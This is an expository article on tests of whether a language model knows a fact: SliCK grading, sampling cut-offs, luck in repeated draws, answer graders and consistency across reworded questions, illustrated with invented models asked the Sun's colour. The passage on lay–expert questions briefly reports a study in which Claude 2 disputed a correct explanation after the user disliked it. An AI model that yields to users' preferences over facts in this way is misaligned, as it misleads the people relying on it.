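# Operational Tests for Whether a Language Model Knows a Particular Fact

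## What would show that a language model knows a fact?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can just look through them to see whether they include the capital of Burkina Faso. Researchers therefore use operational tests, which are procedures with fixed steps that classify one fact as "known" or "unknown" to one model. Some tests count how often the model answers correctly, or check whether its answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Others measure how much its answers vary, ask the model whether it knows the fact, or read its internal states.

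A test can produce a false acceptance, labeling a fact "known" when the model doesn't know it, or a false rejection, labeling a fact "unknown" when the model does know it.

### From a question to a distribution over answers

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a question q and an answer a that consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ,

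P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

A language model assigns some probability to every possible answer to a question, so the answer a user sees depends on the rule for picking tokens. The greedy answer comes from taking the most probable token at every step, so it should always be the same for the same prompt. A sampled answer comes from drawing each token at random according to its probability, so it can change from one draw to the next.

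Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. As the temperature nears zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

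The greedy answer is a convenient stand-in for the model's distribution over answers, but it can mislead. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) points out that greedy decoding can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one a higher likelihood, and that a correct answer often has several forms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model assigns a probability of 0.35 to "Boston" as the site of the Empire State Building, 0.30 to "NYC" and 0.25 to "New York City". The greedy answer is Boston, although the model assigns a total of 0.55 to the right city.

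The prompt matters as well. Researchers often put a few solved examples, called few-shot examples, before the real question to show the model what form the answer should take. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), for instance, put the same eight worked solutions before every mathematics question in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*. A different set of examples gives a different distribution, and sometimes a different answer.

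### Why a single answer is weak evidence

The simplest definition of knowledge in a language model requires only one correct answer. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition, under which a model masters a piece of knowledge if its output for the matching question is one of the correct answers.

A model can answer correctly without knowing the fact, and even an answer that stays stable across rewordings can be a guess. On a multiple-choice question with three options, a blind guess is right a third of the time, and a guess with a clue does better. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may have relied on her Swedish-sounding name. To collect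 cases of the second kind, the researchers had three models complete sentences about people whose names came from a name generator, so there were no facts about them to remember. The models still produced confident completions, defined as those that stayed among the top three candidates across at least five rewordings. The researchers collected 8,352 of these from GPT-2 XL alone.

They also re-examined 1,209 statements that earlier research had counted as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. The model had probably relied on surface cues for 510 of these, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that it had probably not memorised them. GPT-2 XL is old and small, so the shares may well be lower for today's models, but any model can guess a likely birthplace from a person's name.

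A wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks a fact, because a model can hold a fact and fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to each question. They called a fact encoded if the model usually produced it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing name. They called it known only if the model usually answered each of four questions correctly without the passage. Two questions ran in the same direction as the source text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and two ran in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without intermediate reasoning.

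Part of that gap comes from the rules. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all of four tasks, so sampling noise alone would leave some facts encoded but not known. Noise does not explain the rest of the pattern. When models built for reasoning were allowed to reason before they answered, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had missed, but at most 20% of the facts that they had not encoded.

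A wrong answer can mean that the model does not hold the fact (missing knowledge) or that it holds the fact but the prompt or method did not bring it out (an elicitation failure). Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical comparisons, which counts against the common assumption that elicitation failures result from an unlucky choice of words. Recall did depend on direction (GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the source's direction and 74% in reverse) and on how well known the subject was. However, these comparisons concern overall performance, and individual answers can change while the average stays the same. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a model correctly named Nickelodeon as the network of the series *Zoey 101* but switched to MTV when given a variant of the question.

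### Correct, stable, believed or stored

"The model knows it" can mean at least four different things. The model's answer may be correct, meaning that it matches the answer the tester takes as right. The answer may be stable, meaning that the model gives it again when the question is reworded or sampled repeatedly. The model may believe the fact, which *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes to mean that the model has high confidence in the statement relative to the alternatives. High probability alone is not enough, because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. Or the fact may be stored inside the model even if it does not appear in the outputs, which Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

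Correctness and stability do not always go together in practice. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assesses them separately and sorts a model's answers to a question into five statuses. If one answer clearly leads, the model's knowledge is consistent, and either correct or wrong. If several answers share a clear lead, the knowledge is conflicting, and counts as correct if the right answer is among them and wrong otherwise. If no option stands out, or if most outputs are invalid or refusals, the knowledge is absent. Across nine models and four datasets, consistent answers, right and wrong taken together, were more common than conflicting ones. Any test therefore has to account for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, which is an ordinary case.

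In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that a fact a model learns on one task during training often doesn't appear on other tasks, and that the model uses different subsets of its parameters for the same fact on different tasks. If this holds generally, there may be no single answer to whether a model stores a fact, because it may have the fact for completing a sentence but lack it for some other task.

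### What philosophers and computer scientists count as knowing

Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. They then asked 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists, to rate informal versions of the definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, "agree" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagree" means a rating of 1 or 2.

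| A model knows a statement if … | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| it is true, and the model believes it, believes what follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it (true belief) | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| it is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification for the belief (justified true belief) | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| it is in the model's "knowledge bank" (knowledge as a basic notion that nothing else explains) | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
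| it is true, and the model believes it only because of an aim at truth (intellectual virtue) | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| the model believes it, and the belief supports correct predictions on relevant matters (predictive accuracy) | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

The two groups differ most clearly over defining knowledge as true belief, which more computer scientists accept and more philosophers reject. They also differ on whether current models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% answered no and 11% yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. Only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists volunteered, so one computer scientist's answer changes a percentage by almost three points. The wording may also have affected some answers. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in the predictive version put people off, and their short version of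 true belief left out the requirement about what follows from a belief.

Whether a model passes can depend entirely on the definition of knowledge. The same researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The model fails the true-belief definition because these answers contradict each other. It passes the justified-true-belief definition because it could explain step by step why a platypus counts as a mammal, and it passes the predictive definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always true. The true-belief definition seems too strict here, since many people who know what a platypus is would also say that mammals do not lay eggs if asked about mammals in general.

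Most published tests of factual knowledge in models loosely follow the true-belief or the predictive definition. They check whether the model gets a statement right, but not what follows from it. The two definitions with the most support across both groups also require that the model did not get the statement right by luck. There is no agreed way to measure justification or intellectual virtue in a model, and asking many times and in many forms is a crude substitute. It rules out blind luck, but the model could still be guessing correctly from a clue in a name.

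### Judging a test without ground truth

We can check whether the Sun looks white from space, but we have no independent record of whether a model knows this to compare with a test's result. Xiao and colleagues call the true distribution of a model's knowledge unobservable and estimate it from 100 answers to 20 rewordings of each question. Gekhman and colleagues note that the field has no well-defined notion of knowledge for these models. Nobody can therefore measure a test's rate of false acceptances directly, as a doctor might by comparing a quick test with a biopsy.

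Researchers can check a test by seeing whether its verdicts predict the model's later answers. If a test returns "known", the model should go on to answer correctly in wordings, formats or languages that the test did not use. Shi and colleagues ran such a check by recording a model's internal state just before it began to answer and measuring how far that state moved between a plain question and its variants. They first removed the shift common to all questions, then scaled the remainder by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind. Among items that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered correctly in their plain form, accuracy on types of variant that the researchers had held back was 83.8% for items with stable states and 66.3% for those with unstable states. The score therefore has predictive value, but using it to discard every item with an unstable state would throw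 out many facts that the model goes on to answer correctly.

The stability score needs no answer key because it uses only the model's own outputs or states. A test with a key compares the model's answers with the correct ones, for example by counting correct answers or by using SliCK, which sorts facts into four grades based on such counts. A key makes it possible to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but someone has to supply it, and any mistake in it causes a mistake in the verdict. A test without a key works on any question, even one that nobody has answered yet, but it can miss errors that the model makes confidently. On the mathematics questions of Shi and colleagues, Gemma-3-1B answered 2.2% correctly, yet its states were more stable than those of any of the four Qwen2.5 models, which answered between 62% and 76% correctly. Some methods need a key only for training, such as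 a classifier that uses a model's internal states and can then be applied to new questions without one.

### Questions that divide lay people and experts

Researchers can use these tests to choose lay–expert questions, on which the answer most non-specialists give (the lay answer) differs from the one specialists agree on (the expert answer). The answer key is then usually the expert consensus. A model that gives the lay answer may never have learned the expert answer, or it may have learned it and still produce the lay one. The output is the same in both cases, so only a separate test of whether the model holds the expert answer can distinguish missing knowledge from an elicitation failure. Researchers have to run this test before drawing any conclusion about how the model chooses between the two answers, because a model that lacks the expert answer isn't choosing between them.

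The colour of the Sun is a question of this sort. Stanford Solar Center's *How Could You Determine the Color of the Sun from Earth?* describes yellow, orange and red as common misconceptions and white as the colour seen from space. The qualifier "from space" is needed because, as Mayo explains for NASA in *What Color is the Sun??*, sunlight is strongest in the blue-green and the atmosphere removes some of the blue, so without a fixed viewpoint "you can defend almost any answer". *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) lists the question among items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer with popular errors.

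The wording of a question can strongly affect a model's answer. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) sets out three prompts for TruthfulQA items: a plain one, one that warns the model against common myths, and one that only mentions that a Professor Smith received this warning. The user's attitude can also affect the answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reproduces an exchange in which a user gave the correct explanation of why the Sun is white but said they disliked it. Claude 2 then disputed the explanation and claimed that sunlight is not a true mix of all visible wavelengths. This reply alone doesn't show whether Claude 2 lacked the fact or gave way to the user.

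An invented example, with counts chosen for easy arithmetic, makes the tests easier to compare. In this example, a researcher asks four models, A to D, what colour the Sun looks from space, using four wordings that add no hints. For each wording, the researcher collects one greedy answer and four sampled answers from each model, which makes 20 answers per model. The expert answer is white and the lay answer is yellow.

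| Invented model | White | Yellow | Orange | Red | The four greedy answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 white |
| B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 yellow |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 white, 2 yellow |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 yellow |

If the four colours are the only options, the models fit four of the five statuses of Xiao and colleagues: A is consistent and correct, B is consistent and wrong, C is conflicting with the correct answer among its most frequent answers, and D has no knowledge. Without an answer key, a researcher could not tell A from B, because each repeats one answer 20 times. Greedy answers alone would not distinguish B from D, but the 16 sampled answers would, because B gives yellow every time and D gives it once.

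## What do counts of correct answers show?

If a researcher has an answer key, the simplest test is to ask the model the same question many times and count the correct answers. The model probably knows the fact if it is right every time and probably doesn't if it is never right. Most of the difficulty is in the cases between, where the verdict depends on how many answers the researcher collects and what share of them must be correct.

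*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) proposed SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a counting scheme that several later studies adapted. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, would make it answer other questions wrongly if those examples contained facts it did not know. They therefore first had to find out which facts it knew.

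### How SliCK grades a fact

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the database Wikidata into questions such as "Who is [name] married to?". The researchers left out questions with more than one correct answer. They tested the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Such a model relies on few-shot examples, and SliCK varies them because the choice of examples can change the model's answer.

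Its central quantity is P_Correct(q, a; M, T), the estimated probability that model M gives the correct answer a to question q at temperature T when the prompt contains randomly chosen solved examples. The researchers estimated it in four steps:

1. They drew ten random sets of four solved examples, all of the same kind as the question. A question about one person's occupation followed four questions about other people's occupations.
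2. They collected one greedy answer for each of the ten prompts.
3. They sampled 16 more answers for each prompt at a temperature of 0.5, restricting every draw to the 40 most probable tokens. This made 160 sampled answers.
4. They compared all 170 answers with the key. The share of correct greedy answers estimates P_Correct at T = 0, and the share of correct sampled answers estimates it at T > 0.

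| Category | Formal rule | In counts | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_Correct(T = 0) = 1 | all 10 greedy answers correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < P_Correct(T = 0) < 1 | 1 to 9 greedy answers correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | P_Correct(T = 0) = 0 and P_Correct(T > 0) > 0 | no greedy answer correct, at least 1 of 160 sampled answers correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
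| Unknown | P_Correct(T ≥ 0) = 0 | none of the 170 answers correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The sampled answers affect a fact's category only if all ten greedy answers are wrong. In that case, the fact is WeaklyKnown whether one or 70 of the 160 sampled answers are correct. A fact can be HighlyKnown even if many of its sampled answers are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues count the top three categories as known, because a model that sometimes produces the right answer "must have some association with the relevant fact".

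For PaLM 2-S, 24% of the facts were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. These shares varied widely between kinds of question. By the paper's counts for the training questions, 71% of facts about the country where a work originated were HighlyKnown, compared with 3% of facts about musicians' record labels. The overall shares therefore depend on the choice of questions as well as on the model.

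If the four wordings in the Sun example stand in for the ten prompts, the fact falls into a different category for each of the four invented models. It is HighlyKnown for model A because all four greedy answers are white, and MaybeKnown for model C because two are. It is WeaklyKnown for model D because none of the greedy answers are white but five sampled answers are. It is Unknown for model B because the model never answers white.

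D's grade seems too generous for a model that has no knowledge under the scheme of Xiao and colleagues. B's grade could reflect a failure to elicit knowledge rather than a lack of it.

### Checking the grades by fine-tuning

Gekhman and colleagues checked whether the grades predicted PaLM 2-S's later answers. They fine-tuned the model on five sets of questions, one from each category and one with the natural mixture. Then they tested it on people, places and works that did not appear in the training questions, so fine-tuning could teach it how to answer but not the test facts. If the grades were right, the model should do well on HighlyKnown test facts and fail on Unknown ones.

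The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the five training sets. "Early stopping" means the researchers used the model from the point in training when its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training data. "Convergence" means 50 passes, by which time the model reproduced every training answer.

| Category of test fact | Accuracy after early stopping | Accuracy at convergence |
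|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 95.0–98.7% | 55.8–98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 52.9–69.9% | 36.6–68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5–14.1% | 8.5–17.2% |
| Unknown | 0.4–1.8% | 0.7–3.2% |

After early stopping, accuracy ranks the categories in the expected order, with wide gaps between them. The Unknown grade still predicts low accuracy at convergence, where accuracy on those facts never exceeds 3.2%. The HighlyKnown grade does not always predict high accuracy. Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell to 73.5% when the researchers trained to convergence on WeaklyKnown facts, and to 55.8% when they trained to convergence on Unknown facts.

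The training itself caused this drop. Wrong grades cannot explain it, because the test questions were the same each time and the model answered 98.4% of the HighlyKnown ones correctly after training to convergence on other HighlyKnown facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in newer models. When they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on a mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, its accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the Unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the Unknown facts. A SliCK grade therefore applies to one version of a model, and a researcher who fine-tunes the model has to grade the facts again.

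The WeaklyKnown category is the weakest part of the scheme. SliCK counts these facts as known, yet PaLM 2-S answered at most 17.2% of them correctly after fine-tuning. That is well above its accuracy on Unknown facts, so a single correct answer in 160 samples is some evidence of knowledge, but not enough to say that the model knows the fact in any ordinary sense. Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 15–17% to 4–5% when they trained the model only on HighlyKnown facts. They suggest that this training makes weakly stored facts even harder to retrieve.

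The check on the Unknown grade is also limited, because it shows only that the model keeps failing when asked the same question in the same words. A model that holds a fact but can't produce it when asked directly would also fail, and Calderon and colleagues found many such facts. An Unknown grade is therefore good evidence that the model won't give the answer, but weaker evidence that it doesn't hold the fact.

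The number of prompts also matters. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten, the fine-tuned model answered more of the supposedly Unknown facts correctly. They still found, in a comparison they call preliminary, that SliCK picked out unknown facts more reliably than P(True), the probability that a model assigns to a given answer being correct.

### What the choice of cut-off changes

Later studies kept SliCK's category names but changed the rules for assigning them. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. They graded 21,036 facts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten prompts, each containing four examples, and dropped the WeaklyKnown category. They classed a fact as HighlyKnown if the model answered correctly with every prompt, Unknown if it never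 did, and MaybeKnown otherwise. Of the facts, 13% were HighlyKnown, 19% MaybeKnown and 68% Unknown.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, dropped the greedy answers instead. They sampled 32 answers at a temperature of 0.5 and graded each fact by the share that were correct: HighlyKnown from 0.85 upwards, MaybeKnown from 0.30, WeaklyKnown for anything above zero, and Unknown at zero. In their examples, the host of the 1904 Olympics is HighlyKnown because the model answers St. Louis 28 times out of 32, while the winner of the 1974 World Series is WeaklyKnown because the model gets it right only 6 times out of 32.

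These rules can give the same model different grades. Suppose a researcher applies all three to the Sun example, using the four greedy answers for Pletenev and colleagues' rule and the 16 sampled answers for Zhou and colleagues' rule. The grades of models A, B and C stay the same under all three rules, but model D's grade changes.

| Scheme | Model D's correct answers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| SliCK | 0 of 4 greedy, 5 of 16 sampled | WeaklyKnown |
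| Pletenev and colleagues | 0 of 4 greedy | Unknown |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 of 16 sampled (0.31) | MaybeKnown |

With one fewer white answer, D would have been back in WeaklyKnown under the last scheme. Any fixed cut-off on a small number of draws is sensitive in this way. With 32 answers, a share of 0.85 requires at least 28 correct. A model that answers correctly with a probability of 0.9 on each independent draw would get fewer than 28 right about 21% of the time, and so drop to MaybeKnown by chance.

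SliCK's rule for HighlyKnown requires every greedy answer to be correct, so it becomes stricter as the number of prompts grows. If each prompt independently has a 90% chance of producing a correct greedy answer, all ten out of ten will be correct about 35% of the time, and all 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. The rule for Unknown also becomes harder to satisfy with every extra answer. Collecting more answers therefore moves facts from both ends of the scale into the middle, even though the model hasn't changed.

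This makes it hard to compare shares across studies. Kaplan and colleagues graded each fact with 20 prompts of three examples each and report 46.6% HighlyKnown, 32.4% MaybeKnown, 5.3% WeaklyKnown and 15.8% Unknown, apparently for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, their default model. Their HighlyKnown share is nearly double the 24% for PaLM 2-S, but they kept only four kinds of question, partly because more than 30% of the facts in each were HighlyKnown. On test questions of the same four kinds, PaLM 2-S had 60% HighlyKnown, 25% MaybeKnown, 7% WeaklyKnown and 8% Unknown. The newer but smaller model therefore had a smaller share of HighlyKnown facts and about twice the share of Unknown ones, though the larger number of prompts may account for some of the difference.

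The exact cut-off matters more when more facts lie near it. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) found confidence scores close to 1 for known facts and mostly near 0 for unknown ones. With scores like these, moving a cut-off from 0.85 to 0.75 would change few grades. The choice matters more for PaLM 2-S, which had 40% of its facts in the two middle categories. Kaplan and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments by keeping only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, which loses data but gives two clearly separated groups.

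Xiao and colleagues use statistical tests in place of fixed cut-offs. They first test whether the model tends to give invalid answers, then whether its valid answers differ from an even spread over the options. They run further tests only if the answers do differ, to determine whether one answer leads or several share the lead. The verdict is cautious when the model is sampled only a few times, because a few answers are weak evidence against guessing. The method needs a fixed list of options, which most factual questions don't have.

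The grades of Zhou and colleagues predicted behaviour beyond the questions used for grading, even though their cut-offs were arbitrary. The researchers gave models passages containing a false answer and made the error larger step by step. The models soon stopped following the passage on HighlyKnown facts, but they still agreed with it more than 70% of the time on WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts when the error was extreme, such as a census in 2106.

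### Lucky hits and the number of draws

SliCK counts a fact as known if even one of 170 answers is correct. Rules of this "ever correct" kind are vulnerable to luck. If each draw has an independent probability p of hitting the right answer by chance, the probability of at least one hit in n draws is

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model guesses correctly with probability p = 0.01 on each of n = 170 independent tries, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁰, or about 82%. A test that requires only one correct answer would therefore usually give a model credit for a fact it knew nothing about.

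| Chance of a lucky hit per draw | 10 draws | 32 draws | 170 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 16% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 28% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

More draws make a positive verdict weaker and a negative one stronger. If none of ten independent draws is correct, the model could still be right up to 26% of the time (at 95% confidence). That upper limit falls to 9% with 32 draws and to under 2% with 170.

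Real draws are not independent in the way this calculation requires. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the assumption holds for separate completions of the same prompt, but SliCK takes 17 answers from each of ten prompts, and the answers within a group share the same four examples. If those examples steer the model towards the right answer, several of the 17 will probably be correct, and if they steer it away, perhaps none will be. In the extreme case where all 17 answers to a prompt agree, the model has only ten chances to guess correctly, and the 82% falls to about 10%. If all 170 agree, it falls to 1%.

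The sampling settings also make lucky correct answers less likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares each token's probability and rescales the results. A single-token answer with a probability of 1% drops below 0.03% if another token has 60%. A token outside the top 40 is never sampled.

Evidence from many more draws suggests that lucky guesses can be rare on suitable questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They used questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels because these are hard to guess. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being correct by luck, almost every question would have had at least one correct answer.

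Other questions have only a few plausible answers. A model that guesses a country from the sound of a place's name will often be right. This may partly explain why only 5% of facts about which country a place is in were Unknown for PaLM 2-S, compared with 52% of facts about record labels. The colour of the Sun is also easy to guess, and luck is an even bigger problem on questions with just two options.

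Requiring many correct answers makes blind luck an unlikely explanation. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that random guessing on a question with five options is right ten times out of ten about once in ten million tries. But a guess based on a clue, such as "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren, can recur with all ten prompts, and SliCK will then classify the fact as HighlyKnown.

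Programmers use the same "ever correct" measure to evaluate models that write code, under the name pass@k: the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A researcher who has n answers, c of them correct, might estimate it by putting c/n for p in the formula above. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) show that this estimate is biased. The unbiased estimate is

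pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. For model D's 16 sampled answers, five of them white, the chance of at least one white answer in four comes to 82% by this formula and 78% by the biased one.

The formula also shows that studies with different numbers of draws can grade the same fact differently. Suppose a fact is graded WeaklyKnown because exactly one of its 160 sampled answers was correct. A random selection of 32 of those answers would include the correct one only 20% of the time, so a study with 32 draws would usually grade the fact Unknown.

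### Deciding whether an answer is correct

Every count depends on a rule for matching answers with the key. In the SliCK study, Gekhman and colleagues used exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the key. This rule almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects correct answers in a different form. Of the 100 rejected answers the researchers inspected, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the key, and four were more or less specific than the key. Exact match therefore lowers grades. A fact that would otherwise be graded HighlyKnown becomes MaybeKnown if one of its ten greedy answers is a paraphrase.

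Pletenev and colleagues accepted an answer if the key or one of its listed aliases appeared anywhere in the response. This method accepts "New York City" when the key is "NYC", but only if "New York City" is a listed alias. It also accepts some wrong answers, such as "The Sun looks yellow, not white" when the key is "white".

Researchers increasingly use another language model to read the question, the key and the answer and decide whether they match. Exact match and a model grader can give very different scores when a model answers in full sentences. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found a gap of 81.9 percentage points between the two on one model's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Estimates of the graders' accuracy vary. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a grader agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of answers to factual questions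 with a single correct answer. Its instructions were to accept aliases but reject an answer that also offered a conflicting one, so it should reject hedged replies such as "white or yellow". A small check in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) put a grader's accuracy on short answers at 92%.

A grader also needs good reference answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that graders without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers, while graders that rely only on the reference give low scores to correct answers missing from it.

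Counting rules can magnify a grader's small error rates. If a grader's errors are independent and it wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model that gives 170 wrong answers has an 82% chance of having at least one accepted, just as with lucky guesses. If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, about 18% of facts with ten correct greedy answers will lose their HighlyKnown grade. A model often repeats the same wrong answer, and the grader probably judges it the same way each time, so the 82% figure is too high. It would still be sensible for a person to check the accepted answer when it alone keeps a fact out of the Unknown category.

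### Cost

SliCK takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 answers per question, more than 15 million in all, which they give as a reason for testing only one model. For *Inside-Out*, with 1,000 answers per question, they used a single wording of each question to save computation. Applying SliCK to a set of 300 lay–expert questions would be far more manageable, at 51,000 short answers per model.

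SliCK's rules also let a researcher assign the same grades using fewer answers. Once a greedy answer is correct, the sampled answers don't affect the grade, so a researcher can collect the ten greedy answers first and sample only if all ten are wrong. For PaLM 2-S, 47% of the questions would have needed no sampling, and the average number of answers per question would have fallen from 170 to 95 or fewer. Stopping at the first correct sampled answer reduces the number further. Grading can take less work too, as *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* got similar results whether the grader read every answer or only those that exact match had rejected.

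## What does giving the same answer to reworded questions show?

A researcher without an answer key can still reword a question and see whether the model's answer changes. If the question has only one correct answer and the model gives two, at least one of them is wrong. If the model keeps giving the same answer, it may know the fact, or it may be making the same mistake every time.

### Measuring agreement between wordings

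The usual way to measure agreement comes from *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence templates for 38 kinds of fact, such as which network first showed a series. A model should complete "Seinfeld originally aired on …" and "Seinfeld premiered on …" with the same network.

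The researchers recorded a model's top answer for every wording and compared the answers in pairs. If a fact has n wordings and aᵢ is the answer to wording i,

agreement = (number of pairs with aᵢ = aⱼ) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The consistency of a model is the average of this figure, first over the facts of one kind and then over the kinds of fact. It ignores whether the answers are right. A stricter score, Consistent-Acc, requires every wording to produce the correct answer:

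Consistent-Acc = (number of facts with a₁ = a₂ = … = aₙ = key) / (number of facts).

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, early language models that fill in blanks. They measured consistency on the 31 kinds of fact that allow only one answer, and they limited the models to a list of possible answers. The best model, BERT-large, still gave the same answer to both wordings in just 61.1% of pairs. It answered 48.1% of the facts correctly in the original wording and 29.5% correctly in every wording.

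BERT-large's average score of 61% is about what a model would get if it changed its answer on one or two wordings in eight. The score drops quickly because one odd answer creates a mismatch in several pairs. With eight wordings, one odd answer lowers agreement to 75%, and two odd answers that match each other lower it to 57%.

Giving the same answer to reworded questions is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. On facts that BERT-large got right with at least one wording, it gave the same answer to 65.2% of pairs of wordings. On facts that it never got right, it still did so for 48.1% of pairs. In one example, it wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings shown. A simple rule that always gives the most common answer for that kind of fact is perfectly consistent but 23.1% accurate.

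*How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) scores consistency separately for correct and wrong answers, and rates a model higher if it is consistent when right and inconsistent when wrong. *RoParQ* (2025) instead measures how much a model's accuracy varies across three versions of a multiple-choice question, so a model that gets all three wrong counts as perfectly consistent on that question.

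The four invented models from the Sun example show the same problem. Each gave 20 answers, which form 190 pairs, and the four greedy answers form six pairs.

| Invented model | Agreement among all 20 answers | Agreement among the 4 greedy answers | All 20 answers correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always white) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B (always yellow) | 1 | 1 | no |
| C (half white, half yellow) | 0.47 | 0.33 | no |
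| D (four colours equally often) | 0.21 | 1 | no |

Agreement alone still doesn't distinguish A from B. ParaRel uses only the top answer for each wording, like the greedy column, so it would not detect D's guessing. Agreement among all 20 answers mixes two effects, because some pairs of answers come from different wordings and others from repeated draws with the same wording.

### What newer models do

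In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) removed ParaRel entries with conflicting answers, such as a games console attributed to both Sony and Nintendo, and ran the cleaned set on Meta's LLaMA models. Consistency was 0.60 for BERT-large and 0.67 for the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and it rose only to 0.71 for the LLaMA model with 65 billion.

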